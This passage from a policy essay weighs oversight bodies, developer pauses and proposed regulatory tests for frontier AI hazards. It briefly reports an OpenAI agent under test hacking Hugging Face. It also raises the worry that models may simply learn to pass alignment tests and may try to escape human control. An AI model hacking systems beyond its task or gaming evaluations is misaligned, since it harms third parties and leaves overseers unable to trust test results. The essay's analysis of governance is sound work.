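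They may also find little that an auditor can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is less developed than talk of auditing suggests. An accountant compares a company's books with agreed rules, but nobody has an agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, hiring more auditors will add less capacity than their number suggests.

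Public bodies are more independent of the companies, but their powers vary. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, a large team for a government body of this kind. It tests models by agreement with developers and can't order them to withdraw one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary cooperation. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but they had many tasks besides testing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or recall a model.

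The US government has shown that it can act without such a law. In June, it used export controls against two Anthropic models, and an executive order the same month set up a voluntary framework for government access before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this combination as licensing in practice. The government can therefore stop a model, but companies and the public don't know what evidence would lead it to do so.

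Some oversight capacity exists for frontier models, and parts of it have become faster, but none of these bodies has shown that it can contain a serious incident. They also all focus on developers rather than on helping those harmed recover. Six METR staff inside Anthropic may notice a dangerous model, but they can't restore a regional hospital's computer systems, and no one has required Anthropic to fund people who could.

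### Delaying the hazard

Developers can also slow down to give themselves time to improve safeguards. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

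Like the short delays that Toner favours, this is the reverse of offsetting. The pause on general release comes closest to a gate, because it should last until the filters improve. The training delay is planned to end in January whether or not the safeguards have passed a test, though Anthropic could extend it.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project use a model to estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and so does work at other companies.

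Despite the small number, the delay helps Anthropic's security staff, who get the full six weeks to work on the company's own systems before training begins. Hospitals and power companies gain almost nothing, because they have to prepare for the most capable model that attackers can use, whoever makes it. Six weeks is also short compared with the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the Philadelphia police.

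The gain could be larger if several leading companies slowed together, and there are signs that more than one is willing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after tests showed major progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Eleven days later, it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The later issue of *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent under test had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

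These were the companies' own decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without being obliged to. But a regulator can't infer from the delay what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, which is when a binding gate would matter most.

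### Two objections

Supporters of faster deployment could object that the tests would block useful systems. The load test looks especially unfair to new systems, because no response can have worked under a load that has never occurred. Delay also harms people if it keeps a tool for finding software flaws from those who defend hospitals.

Failing a test removes only the credit for capacity, so a system with modest hazards and large benefits could still go ahead. Utah's pilot shows how a regulator can create the missing evidence by starting with few users and a response that takes effect before harm occurs, then expanding if the results are good. Project Glasswing similarly gave a powerful model to selected defenders first.

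The objection still has some force. Staged access favours large organisations, which can show that they are able to respond well, over small ones that may need the help more. Some systems also have benefits that appear only when many people use them. For those systems, the tests would cause a real loss, and a regulator should count it openly rather than treat a weak response as a strong one.

The opposite objection is that the tests are too permissive, because no amount of capacity should count where harm is irreversible. The repair test is largely consistent with this. A strict version of the objection would give no credit even to safeguards that might prevent such harm. That seems too severe for ordinary accidents, since evacuation plans save lives even though death is irreversible.

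For a catastrophe that a society couldn't recover from, the strict version is much stronger. Suppose developers release ten models in turn, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that the safeguards fail to stop. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

If the harm were repairable, people could learn from the first failure and make later releases safer, but after an irreversible failure there may be no later releases. Regulators can still require the best possible safeguards for systems that could cause irreversible harm, as nuclear regulators require emergency plans, without treating those safeguards as permission for a greater hazard.

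The same model can pass or fail the repair test. The developer can withdraw a model after an incident while it runs only on the developer's computers, but once somebody publishes or steals the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator would therefore have to apply the test to how a company releases and guards a model, as well as to what the model can do.
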